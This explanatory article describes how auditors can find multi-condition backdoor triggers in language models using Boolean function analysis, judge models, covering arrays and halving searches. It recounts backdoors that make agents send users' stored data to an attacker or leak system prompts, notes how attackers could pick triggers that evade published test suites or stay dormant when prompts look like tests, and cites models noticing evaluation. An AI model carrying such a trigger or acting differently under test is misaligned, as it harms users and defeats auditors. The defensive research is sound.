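# Detecting conjunction-triggered backdoors with Boolean function analysis

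## Backdoors that need several conditions at once, and the mathematics used to describe them

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs containing a particular trigger. Ordinary testing seldom includes the trigger, so it usually misses the backdoor. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, state the attacker's two aims formally: the model must give normal outputs on clean inputs, and the attacker's chosen output on any input that contains the trigger. Attackers usually insert backdoors through training, because many developers fine-tune models on examples they did not write, or download models that somebody else has fine-tuned.

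The term "sleeper behaviour" means much the same thing but emphasises time, since the behaviour lies dormant through testing and safety training and appears after release. A backdoor can also survive further training. Wen and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that discloses its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), then trained it on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic. The model still disclosed its prompt on about 40 per cent of triggered inputs. It scored 91.55 per cent on the news task, against 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had a backdoor, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

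Many known triggers are a single odd word or string of characters. An auditor who suspects one can, at least in principle, test a vocabulary word by word. That search fails against a conjunction trigger, which activates the backdoor only when several conditions all hold (a logical AND). Any one condition alone has no visible effect. Each condition is a feature, meaning a yes/no property of the input such as a word, a topic, a date or a claimed identity. The number of conditions is the trigger's width, k. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with k, and 1,000 candidate features already form about 166 million triples.

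Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of functions whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, including methods for finding which inputs matter. Whether those methods help an auditor depends largely on how often a conjunction fires and how much each condition matters while the others vary. Both quantities have exact formulas.

### Two documented conjunction triggers

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoor named Back-Reveal into language-model agents, which are models that can call tools such as web search. When triggered, the agent retrieves stored details about the user and sends them to an attacker's server in a request that resembles a search. The trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from one field, which can appear anywhere in the query and in any order. For people who stream video, the three-word version is "OBS" (a recording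 program), "Twitch" (a streaming site) and "RTMP" (a video protocol). For carers of people with Alzheimer's disease, one pair is "memory" and "care".

Zhang and Pei tested three open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters in three fields of use. The firing test, which decides whether an output shows the hidden behaviour, was a mechanical check of the tool-call log for a memory lookup followed by a request to the attacker's address. For each configuration, they ran 1,000 queries containing the trigger and 5,000 general-purpose queries from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions.

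| Keywords in the trigger | Fires on triggered queries | Fires on general queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers thus fired more reliably and with fewer accidents, and scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by only 0.9 per cent. These figures don't show whether the models learned a true AND. General instructions rarely mention streaming software, so a model that fired on "OBS" and "Twitch" without "RTMP" would have scored just as well in both columns. Finding out would require testing queries that contain only some of the keywords. The 0.1 per cent rate in the last column is about five firings in 5,000 ordinary queries. A perfect five-word AND would produce practically none, so these extra firings are something an auditor could detect.

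MetaBackdoor provides the missing test, using a trigger with two conditions. A language model receives information about the position of each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can infer the input's length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to produce a malicious target output only if the input began with the meaningless string "cf" and also reached a certain length. Their first version began producing that output on inputs with "cf" before they were long enough, because the conspicuous token outweighed the weaker length signal. The corrected version produced it on short inputs with "cf" about as rarely as a clean model would, and did so reliably once the length condition was also met.

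Even then, the conditions are not perfectly sharp. In a model whose only trigger was a length of 64 tokens, the same team found that the system prompt leaked on 15 per cent of 60-token inputs and on all 67-token inputs. Trained models only approximate a clean AND, some more closely than others.

### Boolean functions on three features

A Boolean function takes n yes/no inputs and returns one yes/no output. For an auditor, the inputs are the n features under consideration, coded 1 for on and 0 for off, and the output is 1 if the model fires. Three features have only eight possible combinations, so a table can give the whole function. The table below shows three functions of the streaming keywords.

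| OBS | Twitch | RTMP | AND of all three | AND of OBS and Twitch | Parity of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND of all three fires in one row. The AND of "OBS" and "Twitch" fires in two rows, since "RTMP" makes no difference to it. A function that depends on at most k of its n inputs is called a k-junta, so this one is a 2-junta. Every conjunction trigger of width k is a k-junta, and in a real audit n may be in the thousands while k is three or five. Parity, also called exclusive-or (XOR), fires when an odd number of the features are on.

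The influence of a feature is the probability that switching it alone changes the output. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) introduces the idea through voting, where the function is an election rule and a voter's influence is the probability that their vote decides the result. This probability depends on the distribution of the other features; in the basic theory, each is on or off with equal probability. For the three-way AND, switching "OBS" changes the output only if "Twitch" and "RTMP" are both on, which happens a quarter of the time, so its influence is 1/4. In the two-way AND, "OBS" has influence 1/2 and "RTMP" has influence 0. In the parity column, switching any one feature always changes the output, so all three influences are 1.

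The Fourier expansion rewrites the same table as a polynomial. Let A be −1 when "OBS" is on and +1 when it is off, and define B and C in the same way for "Twitch" and "RTMP". A product such as AB is then −1 exactly when an odd number of its features are on, which makes it a parity written in signs. Since (1 − A)/2 equals 1 when "OBS" is on and 0 otherwise, the three-way AND is the product of three such factors:

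(1 − A)/2 × (1 − B)/2 × (1 − C)/2 = (1 − A − B − C + AB + AC + BC − ABC)/8

The numbers in front of the products are the Fourier coefficients, one for each set of features, including the empty set. Each coefficient measures the correlation between the function and the parity of that set. An auditor can compute it by multiplying the output by the product for each input, then averaging over all inputs. The AND outputs 0 in seven of the eight rows, so only the last row contributes and every coefficient is +1/8 or −1/8. The same calculation for the other two columns gives the rest of this table.

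| Set of features | AND of all three | AND of OBS and Twitch | Parity of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| OBS | −1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Twitch | −1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |
| RTMP | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| OBS, Twitch | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| OBS, RTMP | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Twitch, RTMP | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | −1/8 | 0 | −1/2 |

Any set that includes an irrelevant feature has a coefficient of 0, which is how a junta shows up in its expansion.

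The coefficients depend on how the output is coded. If the output is 0 or 1, a parity has two non-zero coefficients, one of them on the empty set, as de Wolf (2008) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*. If the output is instead +1 for "no" and −1 for "yes", the parity of all three features is ABC, with a single coefficient of 1. The second coding also makes the squares of a function's coefficients add up to 1, so each square is the share of the function's "weight" on that set.

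The degree of a function over the real numbers is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. It is 3 for the three-way AND, 2 for the two-way AND and 3 for the parity. Degree can also be defined modulo 2, using a polynomial in the 0/1 values themselves, with 1 + 1 = 0. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that multiplication then corresponds to AND and addition to XOR. If a, b and c are the 0/1 values, the three-way AND is abc, which still has degree 3, but the parity is a + b + c, which has degree 1. A parity of a hundred features has degree 100 over the reals and degree 1 modulo 2, so saying that a function has "low degree" means little without specifying the arithmetic.

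### An AND of k features

The three-feature calculation extends to a trigger with any number of features, k. Suppose each feature is on with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. The AND fires only when all k trigger features are on, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Switching one trigger feature changes the output only when the other k − 1 are on, so each has influence 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, twice the firing rate. Features outside the trigger have influence 0.

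For any set drawn from the k trigger features, only the inputs on which the AND fires contribute to the average that defines the coefficient. These inputs are a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the total, and the product of signs has the same value on all of them, so the coefficient has size 2⁻ᵏ, positive for sets of even size and negative for odd. The k trigger features have 2ᵏ subsets, so there are 2ᵏ non-zero coefficients of equal size. As a check, the squared coefficients must sum to the firing rate, and 2ᵏ × 2⁻²ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ. O'Donnell also proves that a feature's influence equals the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets containing it, for outputs coded as ±1; under 0/1 coding, that sum must be multiplied by four. Half of the 2ᵏ sets contain any given trigger feature, so the formula gives 4 × 2ᵏ⁻¹ × 2⁻²ᵏ = 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, which is the correct influence.

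An auditor who composes test inputs by switching features on and off can set each feature's probability of being on to 1/2. In ordinary use, a given keyword is usually rare. If each of the k trigger features is on independently with probability p, the backdoor fires with probability pᵏ and each trigger feature has influence pᵏ⁻¹.

| Width k | Firing rate, p = 1/2 | Influence, p = 1/2 | Firing rate, p = 1/100 | Influence, p = 1/100 |
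|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/512 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The two halves of the table differ greatly. A three-keyword trigger that would fire on one in eight composed inputs may fire on one in a million natural inputs.

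Rare trigger features also make the coefficients unequal. When p differs from 1/2, the products of signs are no longer uncorrelated with one another. The standard remedy replaces each sign with the feature's 0/1 value minus p, divided by its standard deviation. In the new expansion, a set of j trigger features has a coefficient of size pᵏ⁻ʲ × (p(1 − p))^(j/2), which reduces to 2⁻ᵏ for every set at p = 1/2. At p = 1/100 and k = 3, the coefficient is about 0.00001 for a single trigger feature and about 0.001 for all three together. Most of the small signal therefore comes from the full combination, which the auditor does not yet know.

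Independence is a strong assumption, and it is plainly false for Back-Reveal, because Zhang and Pei chose keywords that tend to occur together so that real users would set off the trigger. The true firing rate among streamers must be well above pᵏ. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, allows some correlation by using distributions in which switching one feature never changes the probability of an input by more than a factor of α. Any setting of k features then has a probability between (1/(1 + α))ᵏ and (α/(1 + α))ᵏ. Setting α = 1 recovers 2⁻ᵏ. With α = 9, the range for three features is 0.001 to 0.729. This is wide, but both ends still shrink exponentially as k grows, so correlation this mild changes only the base of the exponential.

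Parity behaves differently in nearly every way. Each of its k features has influence 1, for any k and any p. It fires on half of all inputs at p = 1/2, and on about 3 per cent even with three features at p = 1/100, so a backdoor with a parity trigger would be unlikely to stay hidden. Identifying the features it uses can still be difficult. All of its weight is on the coefficient for the full set, and at p = 1/2 every smaller set has a correlation of exactly zero with the output. Tabulating how often the model fires with and without each keyword on random inputs would therefore show no pattern, but switching a single keyword in an input would show its effect immediately.

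For an AND, both approaches find a real but weak signal that shrinks at the same exponential rate. Under ±1 coding, an AND of ten features at p = 1/2 has a coefficient of 0.998 on the empty set, so the function is nearly the constant "never fires".

### Three kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can measure depends on the auditor's access to the model. Learning theory distinguishes two kinds of access, which O'Donnell lists from weaker to stronger. With random examples, the auditor receives inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, each labelled with the model's output, but cannot choose them. A log of past conversations provides this kind of access. With chosen queries, the auditor can pick any input and see the model's output.

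In theory, random examples are enough to learn any conjunction. The method Servedio describes starts from a hypothesis that requires every feature to be both on and off, which no input satisfies, and then removes each requirement that a firing example violates. For 100 features, the general bound in that survey gives about 11,400 examples for an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. But a three-keyword trigger with p = 1/100 fires on only one input in a million, so 11,400 examples will almost certainly include none that fire. The method then returns its starting hypothesis, "never fires", which is wrong on only one input in a million. This meets the learning-theory standard for success, but an auditor who relied on it would clear a model that has a backdoor.

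An auditor who can choose the queries depends less on luck. The auditor can put all three keywords into one query, or send two queries that differ in a single keyword, which is the comparison used to define influence. But being able to choose queries gives the auditor no hint about which of the many possible combinations to try.

The third kind of access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which also let an auditor see everything the model computes on the way to an answer. Wen and colleagues used this access to study a model whose trigger was length alone. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using only the model's internal state. In a clean model, the classifier's score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell to 0.90 by layer 34, as the model discarded information it didn't need. In the backdoored model, it stayed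 at 1.0 through every layer. An auditor can detect this difference without looking at the model's answers, though cryptographers have shown that for some kinds of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights. Unlike most auditors, Wen and colleagues already knew that length was the condition to look for and had inputs long enough to set off the backdoor.

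## Choosing the features, the firing test and the test inputs

The formulas so far require a table of yes/no inputs and outputs. A language model takes in text and returns text, so the auditor has to build that table by listing features, deciding which outputs count as firing, and composing prompts with chosen features on or off. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a model with a backdoor look clean.

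### Features and the gaps in a feature list

The simplest features are pieces of the prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats each word, sentence or document as a feature and removes it by replacing it with a mask. The review "Her acting never fails to impress" has six word features and so 64 masked versions, and masking "never" changes the model's rating from positive to negative. The method handles about 1,000 features. But masking can only remove what is already in the prompt, so it suits an auditor who has a prompt that made the model fire. An auditor who is still looking for the trigger needs a list of words to insert.

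People can also write down attributes that no single word captures. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, did this with 12 factors to study ordinary misbehaviour rather than backdoors. The factors included whether the model had a stated goal, whether it faced replacement, and the scenario's date. The team built them into 11 simulated work settings and ran 23 models. Some factors had up to eight values, so even this short list allows about 7.4 million combinations. The team collected 628,653 samples across all models and settings, and found it hard to design settings in which all 12 factors made sense.

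A third source of features is the model's internal state, which at each layer is a long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

state ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Each d is a direction and b is a fixed offset. The h values are never negative, and for any one input nearly all of them are zero. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 32,768 or more directions and counted a feature as on when its h was above zero. They could switch a feature on by adding its direction to the state, or off by setting its h to zero.

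Nobody has to think of these features in advance, but the dictionary depends on the text used to train it. When Antoun and colleagues left the trigger out of that text, the features did not capture the route from trigger to behaviour. Switching on a direction also bypasses the prompt, so even if the backdoor fires, the auditor doesn't learn which words would set it off.

An auditor cannot deliberately switch on a feature that is missing from the list. Suppose a trigger needs three features and the list has only two. The auditor can have both on in a quarter of the prompts, but the third appears only if the surrounding text happens to contain it. If 1 per cent of prompts contain it, the backdoor fires once in 400 prompts, rather than once in eight as it would if all three were listed. If every prompt uses the same template and the template lacks the third feature, the backdoor never fires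 and every measured influence is zero. Varying the surrounding text takes little effort and gives partial protection. Järviniemi and colleagues varied details such as how specific the task instructions were, without trying to measure the effects.

The auditor also has to decide how finely to divide the input. *M³-Test* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, notes that the choice of factors determines what a set of tests is guaranteed to cover. The keywords "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" could be three features, or one feature called "asks about streaming software". Using one feature cuts the trigger's width from three to one, but only if the prompts written for that feature contain all three words.

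### Deciding what counts as firing

Zhang and Pei could check for firing mechanically because they had built the backdoor themselves, but an auditor usually doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is. Software testers face a similar difficulty, the oracle problem, in which test inputs are of little use because nobody knows what the program should output for each one. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe several ways round it in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The simplest is to look only for crashes. Another is to write rules that must hold for every input, and in tests of smart cards such rules caught 80 to 90 per cent of errors. For a language-model agent, a rule might forbid contact with any address outside an approved list. This would catch Back-Reveal's requests to the attacker's server, even if the auditor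 had never heard of Back-Reveal.

Many behaviours break no rule that a program can check. For these, the usual firing test is a second language model acting as judge. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judges a precise description of the behaviour to look for in each setting, and reworded it until mistakes were rare. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has to ask the judge a vaguer question, such as whether the output is harmful or out of place, and should expect more mistakes.

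False alarms matter most when true firings are rare. The table below assumes a judge that catches every true firing and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean outputs.

| Trigger and inputs | True firings per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, each on half the time | 31,250 | 9,688 | 76% |
| 10 features, each on half the time | 977 | 9,990 | 9% |
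| 3 features, each on 1% of the time | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The same judge is therefore good enough for the first search but useless for the last. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that break the site's rules. If θ is the true rate, r the share of true cases the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, the measured rate is rθ + f(1 − θ). When θ is 0.1 per cent, an f of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all flags false.

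Solving for θ gives the corrected rate, (reported rate − f)/(r − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the judge's error rates from outputs that people have labelled. Estimating them precisely enough for a rare backdoor takes many labels. With the ten-feature trigger, the true rate is about 0.1 per cent and f is 1 per cent, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would be about as large as the true rate. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 clean outputs. Even then, the auditor would know only the rate, not which prompts had triggered the backdoor.

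Rerunning the flagged prompts is more useful. The auditor can send each one back to the model and keep it only if the judge also flags the new output. If false alarms are independent from run to run, the 10,000 in the last row fall to about 100 after the second run and one after the third, for roughly 10,100 extra queries. The true firing will probably be kept, since Back-Reveal's three-keyword triggers fired about 97 per cent of the time, which gives about a 91 per cent chance (0.97³) of firing in all three runs.

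Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judge models scored each response three times, with exact agreement rates of 97.3 and 92.3 per cent. Showing the same output to the same judge again therefore adds almost no information. The more consistent judge also agreed less well with human raters.

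Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of items.

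Repeats work better if the judge reads something different each time. Sampling a new output removes false alarms that came from an unlucky sample, and rewording the rest of the prompt removes some that came from its phrasing. Others will remain, since a prompt about malware may draw an alarming but innocent answer every time. If a tenth of the 10,000 false alarms are like this, 1,000 will remain after any number of repeats, and somebody will have to read them. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when their measured rate jumps. They relabel the same posts, then send the positives that moved the rate most to human experts.

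Judges also miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in an agent's transactions and flagged none on one test set. No correction can recover a rate from zero flags. If a judge caught a fifth of true firings, a backdoor that fires on one prompt in 32 would be flagged on only one in 160. Requiring three flags in a row to reduce false alarms would then discard more than 99 per cent of the true firings, if the misses were independent.

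### How often to switch each feature on

A trigger of five independent features, each in 1 per cent of natural inputs, fires once in 10¹⁰ of them, but once in 32 composed inputs if the auditor switches each feature on half the time. Half is not always the best rate, however. If a trigger only needs features to be present, the firing rate is highest when every feature is always on. An attacker can prevent this by also requiring some features to be absent. Suppose the trigger needs a features present and b absent, and the auditor switches every feature on independently with probability p. The backdoor then fires with probability

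pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ

When a and b are both positive, p^a(1 − p)^b is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, with a single peak between them. Its logarithm, a log p + b log(1 − p), peaks at the same p and has slope a/p − b/(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero gives a(1 − p) = bp, so the best rate is p = a/(a + b), the share of the trigger's conditions that require a feature to be present.

| Must be present (a) | Must be absent (b) | Best rate | Firing at best rate | Firing at p = 1/2 |
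|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | every prompt | 1 in 32 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 in 29 | 1 in 32 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 1,024 |

If a trigger requires three features to be present and two absent, including features at the best rate makes it fire hardly more often than including each with probability 0.5. If it requires nine present and one absent, the best rate makes it fire about 40 times as often. The auditor doesn't know these numbers, but can divide the prompts equally among rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The three-and-two trigger then fires on about one prompt in 60, roughly half as often as at a rate of 0.5, and the nine-and-one trigger fires on about one in 96. This seems worthwhile unless the auditor has reason to expect a narrow trigger.

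### How many conditions software faults need

Software testers have worked for decades on faults that appear only when several settings coincide. Their main tool is the covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t features occurs at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six tests that covers all four on/off combinations of every pair among ten switches. Each switch is on in exactly three of the six tests. If a trigger has width t or less and fires reliably, an array for t features will set it off, even if some of its conditions require a feature to be absent.

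How well the array works depends on the choice of t, and software testers have data to guide that choice. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 NIST guide adds two more systems. The figures below are the percentages of failures that a given number of conditions or fewer could trigger.

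| System | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

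NIST reports that it has never seen a failure involving more than six factors. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that they are not guaranteed to find every defect. The evidence has gaps, because only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance system themselves. Some of the browser and server failures counted as involving the most factors may have involved fewer, because the bug reports were unclear and the researchers made cautious assumptions.

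A more basic problem for backdoors is that these faults were accidents or imitations of accidents. An attacker who knows that testers stop at six factors can choose a trigger that needs seven. Deliberate conditions in ordinary code can also be wide. The NIST guide counts the variables in 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, and although 74 per cent use only one, the widest uses 19. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing of neural networks also relies on the assumption that most failures need few factors. That may be reasonable for a network's accidental errors, but it does not limit how many factors a planted trigger can need.

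### Where composed prompts go wrong

Some features exclude each other. A scenario can have only one date, so with eight possible dates, each date appears in at most an eighth of prompts on average. A trigger that needs one particular date and two keywords then fires in one of every 32 prompts, compared with one in eight for a trigger that needs three features that can be switched on independently.

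Covering arrays have the same problem. In the NIST guide's example, a program must run on several operating systems and browsers, but Internet Explorer exists for only one of the systems. The tester gives this rule to the software that generates the array, which then produces nine valid tests in place of the original ten. Deleting the impossible tests from the original array would also remove valid combinations that no other test covers, such as Linux with a newer internet protocol. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test*, compared two such generators on 35 systems. Their method of handling forbidden combinations was up to about a hundred times faster on some large systems. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest array for pairs is easy without forbidden pairs but NP-hard with them, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.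 Their shortcut method still often finds the smallest array.

Deciding which combinations of features to exclude is probably the harder part for text. Testers can check whether Internet Explorer runs on Linux, but a prompt from a twelve-year-old tax lawyer is odd without being impossible. Kuhn and colleagues let testers exclude combinations they consider unnecessary as well as impossible ones. Excluding possible combinations would be a mistake in a backdoor audit, because an attacker who wants to avoid accidental firings has good reason to pick an odd one.

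Crowding limits the switching rate more severely. With 1,000 keywords on the list and each on half the time, an average prompt contains 500 of them and looks unlike anything a user would write. It is also too long to fire a trigger that requires a short input. If the auditor allows about 50 keywords per prompt, p falls to 0.05 and a three-keyword trigger fires once in 8,000 prompts. At ten per prompt, the rate is back to once in a million. Irrelevant text can also change behaviour by itself. When Järviniemi and colleagues added filler to their settings, unsanctioned behaviour rose in Anthropic's models, fell in Meta's and hardly changed in Google's.

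Other features, such as prompt length, are matters of degree. For an access rule that applies between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., the NIST guide replaces the 1,440 minutes of the day with eight test values, most of them at or beside those two times. That works because the specification gives the boundaries, but a backdoor comes with no specification. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to leak at 64 tokens seldom did so even at 60, so an auditor whose "long" prompts had 50 tokens might see no leaks. Trying several lengths helps, but it turns one on/off feature into a group of mutually exclusive values, each of which is on less often.

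Even a short, plausible prompt may look like a test to the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in six open-weight models, a simple classifier using only the internal state could tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7, against 0.5 for guessing. Järviniemi and colleagues found models remarking in their reasoning that they were being tested, most often the Claude 4.5 models. The team's test settings were some way from ordinary use, because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour and the team reworked them until they did. They tried each change on randomly chosen combinations of factors, to avoid favouring the combination they expected to matter. An auditor who keeps adjusting a single prompt until the judge flags it may have found only a false alarm.

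An attacker could make "looks like a test" one of the features that must be absent for the backdoor to fire. If every composed prompt looks like a test, the backdoor will never fire, whatever the value of p. Prompts made by changing a few features of real users' prompts are less likely to look like tests, but they contain the full trigger less often because so few features change in each one.

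## Finding a trigger by random testing and by influence

Suppose an auditor can switch 1,000 features on and off freely and has a firing test that is never wrong. The model has a trigger of width 5, but the auditor doesn't know which five features it uses or whether each must be on or off. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five features, far too many to try one at a time. Random inputs work much better because each input sets all 1,000 features, so it tests one on/off pattern for every set at once.

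### Random testing

If the auditor switches each feature on with probability 1/2, an input matches a given five-feature trigger with probability 1/32. The chance that m such inputs all miss it is (31/32)ᵐ, which drops below 1 per cent at m = 146. This chance does not depend on the total number of features, so 146 inputs would also be enough for a list of a million.

Those 146 inputs have a 99 per cent chance of setting off one particular trigger, but they don't set off every trigger. Each set of five features has 32 possible patterns, so there are about 264 trillion triggers, and a list of 146 inputs misses roughly 1 per cent of them, or 2.6 trillion. The missed triggers don't matter if the auditor draws the inputs after receiving the model. If the list is a published test suite, an attacker can read it and train the model to respond to one of the triggers it misses.

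A list that misses nothing has to be longer. The union bound gives its length: the chance that a random list misses at least one trigger is no greater than the sum of the chances of missing each one. That sum is

(number of five-feature sets) × 32 × (31/32)ᵐ

The expected number of missed patterns falls below 1 at m = 1,046, so at least one list of 1,046 inputs contains every pattern of every five features. With 1,191 random inputs, the chance of covering every pattern is at least 99 per cent. Software testers call such a list a covering array for five-way combinations, and theoretical computer scientists call it a universal set. Doubling the number of features from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 110 inputs.

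Designed arrays can be shorter than random ones, but the extra length helps when a trigger is unreliable. A typical trigger's pattern appears in about 33 of 1,046 random inputs, so testing can still detect the trigger if it fails to fire on one of them. A designed array may contain the pattern only once, in which case a single failure would hide the trigger.

Width matters far more than the number of features. The table keeps n at 1,000, and the last column assumes 1,000 queries a second.

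| Width | Inputs to fire a given trigger (99%) | Inputs to cover every trigger | Time for a given trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 146 | 1,046 | under a second |
| 10 | 4,714 | about 62,000 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 4.8 million | 115 million | 80 minutes |
| 40 | 5.1 trillion | 210 trillion | 160 years |

The widest Back-Reveal trigger had five keywords, so it falls in the easiest row of the table. An attacker who expects random testing can make a trigger harder to find by adding conditions, but each one also makes the trigger more awkward to use.

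The table also assumes that half the features can be on at once. If the features are 1,000 keywords, that puts 500 in each prompt, which is too many. With only 50 keywords per prompt, a trigger that needs five keywords to be present fires on one prompt in 3.2 million, and the number of inputs needed rises from 146 to about 14.7 million. Random testing therefore needs few inputs for features such as dates, claimed identities and formatting, which fit together in a short prompt, but many for long lists of words.

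### Finding the five features by halving

One firing input contains the whole trigger, along with 995 unrelated features. To separate them, the auditor flips a group of features between on and off. The model stops firing exactly when the group contains at least one trigger feature.

This is group testing. *Efficient Quantum Algorithms for (Gapped) Group Testing and Junta Testing* (Ambainis, Belovs and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the Second World War, when army doctors wanted to find a few sick soldiers among many without testing everyone's blood separately, so they tested mixed samples. Halving the group after each positive test finds one sick soldier among n in about log₂ n tests.

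Suppose the trigger uses features 112, 305, 480, 733 and 910. The search for one of them goes as follows, always starting from the original firing input.

| Features flipped | Does the model still fire? | A trigger feature must be in |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | no | 1–500 |
| 1–250 | no | 1–250 |
| 1–125 | no | 1–125 |
| 1–63 | yes | 64–125 |
| 64–94 | yes | 95–125 |
| 95–110 | yes | 111–125 |
| 111–118 | no | 111–118 |
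| 111–114 | no | 111–114 |
| 111–112 | no | 111–112 |
| 111 | yes | 112 |

The auditor then keeps feature 112 fixed and flips the other 999 together. The model stops firing, so another trigger feature remains, and the auditor repeats the halving to find it. Once the auditor has found the fifth feature, the model still fires when all the others are flipped, so the search ends. The five searches take about 50 queries, and the checks between them take another five. No method that relies on yes/no answers could do much better, because identifying one set among 8.25 trillion takes at least 43 answers.

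Noise quickly disrupts this search, because each step relies on the one before. Back-Reveal's five-keyword triggers fired about 98 per cent of the time. The backdoor should fire on roughly half of the 50 queries, and the chance that it fails on at least one of those 25 is about 40 per cent. If the failure came on the fourth row of the table, the auditor would wrongly conclude that features 1–63 contained a trigger feature. The backdoor would still fire after every later flip in that range, so the search would end at feature 63, which is not part of the trigger.

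The mistake is easy to catch, since flipping feature 63 alone doesn't stop the model firing. The auditor can also prevent it by repeating only the queries on which the model doesn't fire, because false alarms are rare enough that a single firing is strong evidence. Two repeats reduce the chance of a wrong "no" from 2 per cent to about one in 125,000, and the whole search still takes fewer than 170 queries. Even if the trigger worked only half the time, allowing up to 13 attempts at each step would keep the total chance of such an error below 1 per cent and require at most about 700 queries.

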